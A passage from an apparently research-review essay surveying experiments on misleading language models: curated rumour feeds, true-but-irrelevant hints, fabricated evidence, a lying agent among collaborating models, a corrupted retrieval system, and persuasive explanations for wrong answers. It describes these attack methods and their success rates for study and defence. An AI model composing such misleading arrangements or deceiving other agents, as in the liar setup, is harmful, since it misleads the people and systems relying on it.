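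On the *Charlie Hebdo* claims, the full procedure produced an acceptance rate of 77.0 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent when a single model did the whole job from one prompt. Leaving out the separate ordering step gave 69.7 per cent, and leaving out the revisions gave 63.5 per cent. The full procedure also had many more attempts than the single model, so the difference between them doesn't show that dividing the work among several roles helps. Drafts typically needed about three rounds before approval, and so did the ordering. A single model allowed to revise its work as often would have been a fairer comparison.

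The main results also lack a baseline, so a model may have accepted some rumours that it would have called true without reading the feed. A later test partly fills this gap by having Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B judge 158 of the rumours with and without the feeds. The models called between 6 and 20 per cent of them true without the feeds, and between 57 and 89 per cent true after reading them. Replacing the real names in the same text with invented ones hardly changed the higher figures, so the models weren't just recalling famous events. The main evaluation still has no condition where a model reads ordinary posts in date order and then judges the same claim, which would separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of reading about the event at all.

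### How many of the rumours were false?

In this dataset, a "rumour" is a claim that was unverified when it was posted, and it may be true. The definition comes from *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018), which released the version with these labels. Journalists later labelled each rumour true, false or still unverified.

Hu and colleagues excluded rumours labelled true, so none of the 1,090 targets was officially confirmed. Adding up the labels for the six events gives 402 false rumours and 688 unverified ones, so about 63 per cent of the targets were never shown to be false. For the Ferguson event, 8 were false and 266 were unverified. The acceptance rate therefore measures how often models endorse a claim that the evidence supposedly doesn't establish, which is not the same as how often they endorse a false one.

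In one of the paper's own examples, the claim was that the Ottawa gunman had converted to Islam, and the draft behind the feed mentioned reports of a conversion. Four of five runs accepted the claim, but a judge model that reviewed them rejected it. News organisations did report that the gunman was a convert, so the four runs were probably right about the fact and the judge wrong. In the Germanwings example, the rumour was that the plane vanished from radar at 9.39, and the draft said that the radar signal was lost and that a "timestamp showed 9:39 UTC". Most readers would take that as support. The model had to say whether the feed supported the claim, and the ordinary version of the question seems to have allowed only "true" or "false", so some of the acceptances may be fair answers given those options.

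The number of separate claims is probably also smaller than 1,090, because Kochkina and colleagues count conversation threads, and many threads repeat the same rumour. They say that the four smallest events in the dataset each have a single rumour story at their core, yet one of these, Putin's absence, contributes 126 targets. The published percentages also suggest a smaller number. Most of the Putin rates are exact thirtieths (20 out of 30 is 66.7 per cent, 5 out of 30 is 16.7), which is what six claims with five runs each would give. The same arithmetic for the other events suggests 11, 33, 33, 35 and 40 claims. The total is 158, which is exactly the number of claims Hu and colleagues report for their later tests, after removing duplicates. With 158 claims, the finding that most of these models accept most of the claims still holds, but small differences between models or events are not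 reliable.

The setting was simulated too. The models read only the feed the sender composed and couldn't search for anything else. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in January that a real platform would add its own ranking of posts, a varied population of users and people who contradict the rumour. The experiment is closer to a company reading only a supplier's own documents than to a person using a busy social network.

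### Why agreement adds so little

A natural safeguard is to compare several answers. Hu and colleagues had five runs of the same model vote on each claim. Depending on the model family, the majority accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the claims. They also gave the feed and all five written reports to a judge model, which accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had accepted 76.8 per cent of the claims when it read the feeds itself, so a stronger judge might have rejected more.

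Voting helps when each voter is usually right and the voters make different mistakes. If five voters each independently accept a misleading claim 30 per cent of the time, a majority accepts it only 16 per cent of the time. If each accepts it 70 per cent of the time, voting raises the rate to 84 per cent. If all five always give the same answer, voting changes nothing. The rates after voting were close to those of single models, which suggests that the five runs mostly gave the same answer.

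Even a unanimous vote would have given the judge little additional evidence about the event, because the analysts all relied on the same feed, which the judge had also read. Given that feed, they would have written the same reports whether Merabet died first or last, so the reports should not change the estimate the judge made from the feed. Five reports would be stronger evidence if the analysts had read different sources, or if one of them had used information about the event from its training. The reports can also help a judge that has overlooked something in the feed.

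A purchasing system could easily make this mistake if three models each summarise the supplier's file and a fourth compares the summaries, because all four depend on what the supplier put into the file.

### Removing the most influential post

To find out how much a single post contributes, Hu and colleagues used a separate set of 223 misleading feeds about 37 claims, and six small open models whose answer probabilities they could read directly. They did the following for each feed:

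1. They showed the model each post alone, and measured how much it raised the odds of the answer "true" compared with no posts at all.
2. They deleted the post with the largest effect and had the model judge the rest of the feed.
3. They restored it, deleted one of the other posts at random, and compared the results.

Removing the most influential post turned a "true" verdict into "false" in 15.5 per cent of the feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent for a random post. These percentages are of all 223 feeds, including those where the model hadn't accepted the claim to begin with. The six models accepted it in about 60 per cent of the feeds on average, so removing the most influential post reversed roughly a quarter of the "true" verdicts, and the models still accepted the false conclusion in the rest.

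The most influential posts also lost most of their effect in other feeds. Hu and colleagues inserted them into 349 feeds of ordinary reporting about the same event, and the odds rose in some models and fell in others, with an average change near zero. This fits the idea that the surrounding posts matter as much as the post itself.

In misleading feeds, some posts influenced the model a great deal when shown alone, and others hardly at all. The effects were more even in ordinary feeds. If one misleading feed and one ordinary feed are picked at random, the misleading one is more uneven about 72 per cent of the time, so unevenness looked like a possible warning sign.

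But sound arguments had the same pattern. Hu and colleagues built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, such as the order of events, and used the same procedure to write narratives whose conclusions did follow from the posts. Three models accepted at least 96 per cent of these conclusions. For Llama 3.1 8B, sound and misleading narratives were about equally uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the sound ones tended to be more uneven. A threshold set on short, plain fragments would have flagged between 81 and 100 per cent of the sound narratives. There were only 48 sound narratives, but the failure is too large for sample size to explain.

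This makes sense in hindsight, since good evidence also changes a reader's mind. A customer's complaint about a burst valve should influence a buyer more than a page about office locations, but a filter that removed whatever influenced the model most would remove the complaint. Detecting a misleading arrangement requires checking whether the statements support the conclusion, which Hu and colleagues' own defence, Grounded Monitor, is designed to do.

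### One true statement about the wrong thing

A sender may be able to mislead a model with one true statement instead of a sequence of posts. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with a hint that is true but doesn't answer the question. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. She was Swiss, but the hint says that he married a German student in 1931, who was his second wife.

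Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered about 48 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint. With a misleading hint, this dropped to 23 per cent in English and 25 per cent in Farsi. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from about 22 per cent to 67 per cent in English and 66 per cent in Farsi, with DeepSeek-V3 the highest at 77 per cent in English. GPT-4o seems to have been the least affected. However, its English results with the hint match its Farsi results without one to two decimal places, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

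These rates probably overstate how easily the models are misled. The models couldn't answer about half of the questions on their own, and the prompt introduced the hint as "a piece of information". They had to reply with the number of an option, so they couldn't point out that the hint was irrelevant. A person in that position would also treat the hint as relevant.

Models often followed hints that they had not judged to be true. When Shafiei and colleagues asked whether each hint was true, without including the question, DeepSeek-V3 answered yes for only 36 per cent of the English hints. Hints also changed a model's answer more often when the model had judged them uncertain than when it had judged them true. This may be because a model with little knowledge of a subject can neither confirm the hint nor answer the question without it. Asking a model whether a statement is true is therefore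 a poor way to predict whether the model will rely on that statement.

In *MisleadQA*, true statements misled models much less often, in 29 per cent of cases. The models already knew the answers and could also reply "insufficient information". If the question is about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, for example, the misleading statement correctly gives the wage for 2016. *MisleadQA* also tests a matched false statement, which gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Such false statements misled the models in 75 per cent of cases.

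The gap grew when the models also received a statement of the correct answer:

| Statement | Alone | With the correct statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, about the wrong year, place or person | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False, about the right one | 75.4% | 21.0% |

A true statement about 2016 doesn't conflict with a true statement about 2015, so a model can use both and still answer correctly. When a false statement contradicted a correct one, the models tended to favour whichever came first. The false statement misled them in 38 per cent of cases when it preceded the correct one, and in 4 per cent when it followed. The valve supplier's remark about the audit therefore works only if nobody else mentions that the new plant hasn't been audited. One sentence from an employee or a trade magazine could be enough to correct the false impression. A lie about the audit would be more likely to mislead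 the model despite being contradicted, but the supplier would also be more likely to be caught.

The tests used single, explicit claims, and the correct one answered the question directly. In a long file, the fact that corrects a misleading impression may be harder to recognise, and the models had some trouble even with these easier tests. When asked separately, they recognised in only 62 per cent of cases that the true statement didn't apply to the question. Even when they did, they gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. Telling them to use only statements that applied halved the errors, but they then declined to answer 78 per cent of the questions, although they had known all of the answers. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering.

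### Fabricated evidence

The false statements in *MisleadQA* were blunt. In January 2026, Wan and colleagues used more refined fabrications, such as invented expert opinions and alleged leaks, in their test MisBelief. The test has 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. The hardest stay close to a real news article but change its logic slightly or leave out a key detail. Models rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

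On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with the refined evidence. Fabricated evidence from an earlier method produced a rating of 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence, perhaps because GPT-5 detected that something was wrong. The effect therefore depended on the quality of the fabrication. The advice also changed in 29 per cent of cases, from a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one.

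The MisBelief results aren't evidence about true statements, but a fact-checker can't easily refute the evidence used in MisBelief or in Hu and colleagues' feeds. MisBelief's evidence has no record to check it against, and each post in the feeds passes a fact-check.

In August, *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group of models would catch a false statement if some of its members knew better. It used newer models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. In each of 120 stories, an object moves from one container to another, and five copies of a model each see only some of the moves. Together they have enough information to work out where the object ends up. Two copies see the last move. In one version all five are honest, and in the other, one of those two lies about what happened.

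When everyone was honest, at least three of the other four members reached the right answer in 72.5 per cent of runs. With one liar, the share fell to 14.2 per cent. About half of the failed runs ended in a majority for the liar's answer, and the rest ended without agreement. The second witness still told the truth, and the others referred to that testimony about as often as to the liar's. But in their statements they endorsed the false account 71 per cent of the time and the true one 25 per cent. About 85 per cent of the damage occurred as soon as the members had read each other's testimony, before any discussion.

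Yan and colleagues also ran a version with GPT-5.5 in which the key witness spoke once and then left. The others still found the right answer in 93 of 120 stories when the witness gave no evidence, but in only 37 when the witness made one false statement. Silence did little harm here because the remaining members had enough evidence between them, whereas a lie competed with that evidence. This matches the pattern in *MisleadQA* and suggests that omission and misdirection work poorly against a receiver with other good sources.

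Of the three kinds of lie, inventing an extra move did the most damage. Passing off a true but outdated report as the latest news did the least, and it is the closest of the three to rearranging true statements. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own cut wrong majorities by 90 per cent, but the groups didn't reach the right answer more often. The observers made the groups more hesitant, which is useful only if somebody then finds out what happened.

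### Does more reasoning help?

Hu and colleagues concluded in January that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead in this way. A model that works harder to connect the posts might well see more connections that aren't there. But the evidence for this is thin.

In the November figures, telling two small models to reason step by step about the *Charlie Hebdo* feeds raised acceptance from 67.8 to 70.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.9 to 81.7 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-7B. The January paper gives DeepSeek-R1-7B's starting rate as 77.0 per cent. If these rates rest on 35 claims with five runs each, the November increases amount to about six and twelve answers out of 175, which could easily be chance.

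The other part compares models. DeepSeek-R1-7B and 14B, which DeepSeek trained to reason, accepted 79.2 and 76.8 per cent of the claims over all six events. Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes accepted 67.1 and 71.9 per cent, but these pairs also differ in other parts of their training. Wan and colleagues likewise report that belief scores were 23.1 per cent higher in a reasoning model, Qwen-Turbo, than in standard ones. On their hardest claims, however, Qwen-Turbo averaged 4.05, almost the same as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 4.07, and GPT-5 scored a little lower than both.

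This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models resist framing when a calculation settles the question. Here no calculation can, because the seven posts leave out the fact needed to establish when Merabet died. The best a model can do is notice that no post gives the order of deaths. Reasoning could help if the model used it to look for what the feed leaves out, but could hurt if it led the model to fill in the missing information itself.

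The other experiments also don't settle whether step-by-step reasoning hurts. *TruthTrap* didn't test it, *MisleadQA* switched it off where it was available, and Yan and colleagues set it to low or none. For true statements arranged to mislead, the evidence that reasoning hurts is therefore limited to a few small models from early 2025 or before.

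## Experiments on vague and ambiguous information

The valve supplier reported a "small number" of failures, so the reader has to guess how many valves failed. Researchers often use "ambiguity" for this vagueness and for two other problems, although a careful adviser would handle each of the three differently.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a careful adviser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has two readings | "We replaced all faulty valves and seals." (Every seal, or only the faulty ones?) | Asks which is meant, or gives advice for both readings |
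| Too vague to settle the question | "A small number of valves failed." | Asks for the number, and treats the question as open until it arrives |
| Hedged, to signal doubt | "Poor installation possibly caused the failures." | Keeps the explanation in play with lower confidence |

These categories overlap because many hedges are also vague. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability, and their answers varied most for "possible". *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) points out that a message's risk depends on the model reading it, since a model may consistently resolve an ambiguous message but tend to misread one that looks clear.

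When information is ambiguous, models often neither ask for clarification nor give more than one reading. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested how models interpret unclear situations between couples, friends, teachers and students, and managers and staff. The models rarely preserved the uncertainty and usually settled on one coherent interpretation that the user could act on.

### Ambiguities planted in business decisions

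Models do better when someone tells them to look for ambiguity. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, wrote 30 business scenarios and planted three ambiguities in each, drawn from four types: missing circumstances, vague terms, conflicting statements and sentences with two readings. In one scenario, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion. The company's constitution bans features that create psychological dependency, but an investor demands as much daily use as possible. The launch also depends on an undescribed summit, and the product must achieve an undefined "broad market adoption".

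Four models received definitions and examples of the four types and had to name exactly three per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 95.6 per cent correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.2, GPT-5.1 87.8 and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3. These scores are high partly because three of the four types were present in every task, so random guessing would average 75 per cent and no model could score below 67. To get a task fully right, a model had to identify the one absent type. Gemini did this in 26 of the 30 tasks, Claude in 23, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15, while random guessing would succeed in seven or eight.

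All four models found nearly every vague term and every conflict. They were less reliable on sentences with two readings. Of 22 such sentences, Gemini found 19, Claude 18, GPT-5.1 14 and DeepSeek 12. A supplier's "small number" should therefore be easier to catch than its "faulty valves and seals", at least for a system instructed to check. The test doesn't show how often models detect either without such instructions.

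### What clarification did to the advice

Three management academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used the answers to write two more versions of each task, one with a single ambiguity left and one with none. Gemini gave advice on all 90 versions, each in a new session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the advice from 1 to 5.

The average grade for keeping to the task's constraints rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Grades for the recommendation's soundness and the quality of its justification also rose. Clarification had no detectable effect on how actionable the advice seemed. A manager therefore can't tell from a confident, practical plan whether the model had the facts or guessed them, although actionability grades were so high throughout that a small effect would have been hard to see.

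Some of the improvement came from new information rather than clearer wording. In the companion scenario, the clarified text added that the summit would lead to strict limits on addictive design, which favours the cautious option. Gemini recommended that option both times, but with the ambiguous version it had to guess what the summit would decide. The grades measure the quality of the advice, so they don't show how often clarification changed the recommendation.

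The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Sixteen practising managers graded the answers to ten of the scenarios, and their average grades put the answers in much the same order as Claude's did (a correlation of 0.72). But they gave an average of 4.66 for keeping to the constraints, compared with Claude's 3.20, and they hardly agreed with one another.

### When the clarification is itself flawed

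The academics had no reason to mislead the model. Ozturk Birim and colleagues inserted a flawed instruction into three clarified tasks to see what happens when the person giving the instructions makes a mistake.

| Flawed instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" of a global product | Challenged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
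| Move half of the bottle customers to tubes but keep bottle sales at 100 per cent | Challenged | Challenged | Noted the flaw, then tried to comply | Accepted |
| Invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted |

The table has one prompt per row, so it only gives examples and can't support a ranking of the models. The bottle instruction isn't strictly impossible, because the company could find new bottle customers. GPT-5.1's attempt to make it workable was therefore perhaps reasonable.

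The 100-user definition is the most relevant to strategic ambiguity. It replaces a vague phrase with an exact number, and three of the four models accepted the number although it made no sense. Asking an interested party for clarification is therefore only a partial remedy. A supplier asked to define "a small number" might reply "under 5 per cent", which for 4,000 valves allows up to 199 failures.

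### The same information as fact and as hearsay

A supplier can also weaken damaging information by attributing it to somebody unnamed, as in "someone said that a valve burst". Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much this changes a model's estimate. Each item pairs a scene, such as wet ground and people with umbrellas, with a statement about it, such as "it has rained". A further fact makes the statement more or less likely. For example, news of a water-splashing festival nearby would make rain less likely. The model estimates the probability of the statement without the further fact, with the fact introduced by "Here is something else you learned", or with the same fact introduced by "Someone said that".

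If *p₊* is the model's estimate after a fact that supports the statement and *p₋* its estimate after one that counts against it, the average movement in the right direction is

*s* = (*p₊* − *p₋*) / 2

Jhang tested 15 model configurations on 120 or 240 scenes each. When the prompt presented the information as fact, *s* ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The hearsay wording reduced *s* by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations and had no clear effect in the other two. Eight of the configurations are below.

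| Model | Movement when presented as fact | Reduction with "Someone said that" | Change when asked for five estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 | −2.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | −13.7 |
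| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | −2.3 |

In all eight models, hearsay from an unnamed person had at least two thirds of the effect of the same information presented as fact. Whether that is too much depends on how reliable "someone" is, and Jhang had no human estimates for comparison. The fact wording also affirms that the information is true, so the reduction reflects the difference between the two introductions, not the effect of hearsay alone. The reduction was the same when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at low instead of high reasoning effort.

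In all seven configurations where Jhang compared the rates, the hearsay wording made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, so the models weren't simply giving hearsay less weight. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened in 12.5 instead of 7.9 per cent of cases. One scene shows two college football players in a game. When the prompt stated as fact that the players were all ten years old, a smaller Gemma model cut its estimate for the statement from 80 per cent to zero. When the prompt reported only that someone had said so, the estimate rose to 100 per cent. Ignoring such an absurd rumour would have been sensible, but the rumour was no reason to become more confident. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that people say "someone said" when they doubt the claim themselves.

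In GPT-6.1 Sol, presenting facts as hearsay weakened the unfavourable ones more than the favourable ones. An unfavourable fact lowered the estimate by 24.7 points, but by only 16.5 as hearsay. A favourable fact raised it by 25.9 points, and by 23.3 as hearsay. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar pattern, but OLMo-2 showed the reverse. Jhang noticed this difference only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If that test confirms it, a supplier could gain by passing on complaints as rumours.

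### One estimate or five

The last column of the table shows the results when Jhang asked models for five weighted probabilities instead of one and took the weighted average. Models asked for one number often give an extreme one, and a model already at 100 per cent can't go higher when given more support. Asking for five probabilities reduced the share of answers within 5 points of 0 or 100 from 42.0 to 4.9 per cent in OLMo-2, and from 25.2 to 14.4 per cent in GPT-6.1 Sol.

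But OLMo-2 also lost about two thirds of its response to the evidence, and Qwen3-8B lost over 40 per cent. The larger models in the table lost much less. So a system that reports moderate probabilities may be appropriately cautious or may be ignoring what it reads, and the probabilities alone don't show which. In a smaller test on 30 scenes, having GPT-4.1-mini write a few sentences of reasoning before giving a single estimate made it better at telling favourable from unfavourable facts. Its score rose from 0.86 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

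### Models as the better-informed sender

The party that writes the vague message may also be a language model. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the sender's position in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender knows the state *θ* and wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by the bias *b*. They divided the range of states into 20 equal parts and measured how much each message revealed about which part the state was in:

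*information* = *I*(*θ*; *m*) / *H*(*θ*)

*H*(*θ*) is the initial uncertainty about the part, and *I*(*θ*; *m*) is the amount by which the message *m* reduces it. A score of 1 means the message identifies the part, and a score of 0 means it gives no information about the part.

| Bias | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
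| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages. Messages became less informative as the sender's and receiver's interests diverged, but far less than theory predicts. The models typically reported the true state plus their bias instead of becoming vague. For example, they reported a state of 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 as "0.62". A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true state.

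Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A third of the prompts stressed accuracy and honesty, so that instruction can't have stopped the models from exaggerating.

Some models could be vague when the prompt pointed them towards it. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four models without reasoning almost never did. The formula is in textbooks, so the successful models may have recalled it.

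The experiment also does not show that models would stay candid when vagueness benefits the sender. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, and it learned to undo any constant exaggeration. With such a receiver, a vague sender only does worse. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next test a setting where vagueness benefits the sender.

Because the models sent the messages, these results don't show how a model interprets a vague one. They are relevant when one model summarises information for another. If the supplier's model writes the safety summary and exaggerates by a constant amount, the buyer's model can correct for it only if it knows that amount. Summaries can also remove expressions of doubt unintentionally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos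 tended to lose the speakers' conversational hedges, and that any increase in formal hedges was smaller than this loss. A model that reads only the summary can't lower its confidence in response to the missing hedges.

### Evasive answers and the missing experiment

*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a competition that used 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews. Programs had to label each politician's answer as a clear reply, a clear refusal or ambivalent. The third-place entry, *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), combined several models and reached an average F1 score of 0.85 across the three labels. The scoring was generous because a label counted as correct if it matched any one annotator's.

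AI systems seem to miss vagueness when an answer sounds confident. In an example from *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an interviewer asks for a specific target for reducing violence, and the answer is "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier, a smaller language model trained for this task, labelled it a clear reply. It also mistook some short, blunt answers for hedging.

*EvasionBench* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting evasion in company executives' answers to questions about earnings. According to the paper, no large benchmark for detecting evasion existed before. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025) found that careful wording in draft legislation can keep a model that reads it from identifying whom the legislation benefits.

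These tests measure whether a model detects evasion or hidden interests, not whether vague wording changes its advice. There are far fewer direct tests of how models respond to strategic ambiguity than of how they respond to framing.

An experiment could fill the gap by using invented suppliers that have each delivered 4,000 valves. Each supplier would have between 0 and 200 failures, with every number equally likely. Suppliers with ten or fewer failures would state the number, and the rest would write "a small number". The model could ask a question before estimating the number of failures and recommending whether to renew the contract. The estimate is needed because an "uncertain" recommendation could have causes other than the vague wording, such as wording that emphasizes losses.

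Suppliers who report "a small number" of failures would have about 105 on average, so a model that estimated ten would have been misled. An estimate of 105 would be right on average, though not necessarily for any one supplier. In one condition, the prompt would state the rule that the suppliers follow. In another, it would state only that they all keep failure logs and want their contracts renewed. If the model did well only when given the rule, its weakness would be in inferring what a supplier gains from being vague. If it did badly in both conditions, it would be failing to use the information in the prompt. A further condition would attribute the same phrase to an inspector who has no stake in the contract and remembers the number only roughly. This would test whether the model treats all vagueness as a sign of bad news.

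## Experiments with people who rely on AI advice

Even if a supplier misleads the valve buyer's system, a purchasing manager still makes the final decision, and many companies count on that person to catch the system's mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision, let *s* be the share of cases in which the system recommends the right option, *a* the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones that the person rejects. The share of correct decisions is then

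*sa* + (1 − *s*)*r*

Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time, and the manager rejects half of its mistakes but also a tenth of its good advice. The manager then decides correctly 86 per cent of the time, which is worse than always following the system. To do better than the system, the manager has to tell its wrong advice from its right advice more reliably.

### A corrupted retrieval system

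In *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI agents on an invented decision task with known right answers. Both used a retrieval system to help them decide. The system worked normally in the neutral condition. In the manipulated condition, it drew on corrupted sources, and the model had standing instructions to reframe whatever it retrieved. The manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points among people and up to 28 among agents that decided in people's place. The paper's abstract reports these figures without sample sizes.

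Even after disclosure, only 60 per cent of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation, and the false-positive rate among people was 30 per cent. As a rough illustration, suppose people overruled a system whenever they suspected it, so that *r* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.7. By the formula above, they would do better than the system only if it was wrong more than a third of the time. Agents had a higher false-positive rate, at 48 per cent, but they corrected their first decision after new evidence 93 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people.

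The result doesn't show how much harm the reframing did by itself, because the manipulated system also had corrupted sources. If those sources contained false facts, people might have decided just as badly after reading a neutral summary. Separating the effects of sources and framing would take four conditions, combining accurate or corrupted sources with neutral or slanted summaries. The valve supplier most closely matches the condition with accurate sources and a slanted summary.

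It is also unclear whether people are generally easier to mislead than agents. When the MIT Media Lab varied the order, price and rating of options and added nudges (small cues that favour one option), agents were far more susceptible than people. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* describes the same pattern for defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. One possible explanation is that a person can ignore a highlighted option and still see the facts, but needs another source to get the facts when the first is corrupted. The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on the starting point, since a group that was already doing badly has less to lose.

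### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

A manager who asks why the system recommends renewal will usually get a fluent explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can't change a model's answer but can change how the model explains it. They varied explanations in four ways:

- the style of reasoning, such as a step-by-step account or an analogy
- the evidence, which could be citations and statistics, equations, or neither
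- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- the layout, with or without visual emphasis

The 205 participants, whom the researchers recruited from a US university and an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw 40 exam questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each answer, and said whether their trust came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge or their view of AI. Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap as

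*ΔT* = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

A reader who could tell the two apart would have a large negative gap.

| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |
| Based mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Based mainly on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
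| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 4.92 | 3.82 | −1.10 |

In about 65 per cent of ratings, people relied on the explanation, and they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. On hard questions and business questions, they trusted the wrong answers more. A purchasing manager's question about valves is a business question and probably a hard one, so this is evidence against the idea that asking for reasons protects the manager. People who used their own knowledge did much better, though they still gave wrong answers a middling score.

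Fan and colleagues conclude that less educated, younger and more trusting participants were the most vulnerable, but the averages only partly support this. People whose education ended with high school trusted wrong answers about as much as those with a master's degree (4.37 and 4.38), but they trusted right answers less (4.63 and 4.95). Education seems to have helped people recognise good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. Participants aged 65 or over trusted wrong answers least (3.92), while those aged 55 to 64 trusted them most (4.74), compared with 4.49 in the youngest group. People who strongly distrusted AI gave low scores to everything and rated wrong answers slightly above right ones.

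Fan and colleagues recommend watching for authoritative evidence in a neutral tone, but support for this advice is also mixed. Citations and statistics appear in four of the ten most persuasive combinations and none of the ten least persuasive, which fits the advice. However, a neutral tone appears in six of each. The order of the list is partly luck, because there are 126 combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) supports the point about authority. In its experiment with 120 participants, cues of authority affected people more than other kinds of manipulative framing did, and their effect took longest to wear off.

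The ratings measure trust, and participants did not have to act on any answer. Everyone who saw a wrong answer also saw an explanation for it, so some of the trust may have come from the answers themselves. The explanations supported false conclusions, so they probably contained false claims, which the valve supplier avoids. The study is better evidence about whether people notice that a system has gone wrong than about whether true statements can mislead them directly.

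### Medical advice and its wording

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured decisions instead of trust. They use "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where a model's presentation leads someone to a worse decision than a rational reader would make with the same information. They combined an experiment on people with a simulation, and the two support different conclusions.

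In the experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing examination. They chose an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their choice, which produced 939 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, and with every model, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The table below covers five of the models, and its last two columns give percentages of all answers.

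| Model | Model's own accuracy | Person changed from wrong to right | Person changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

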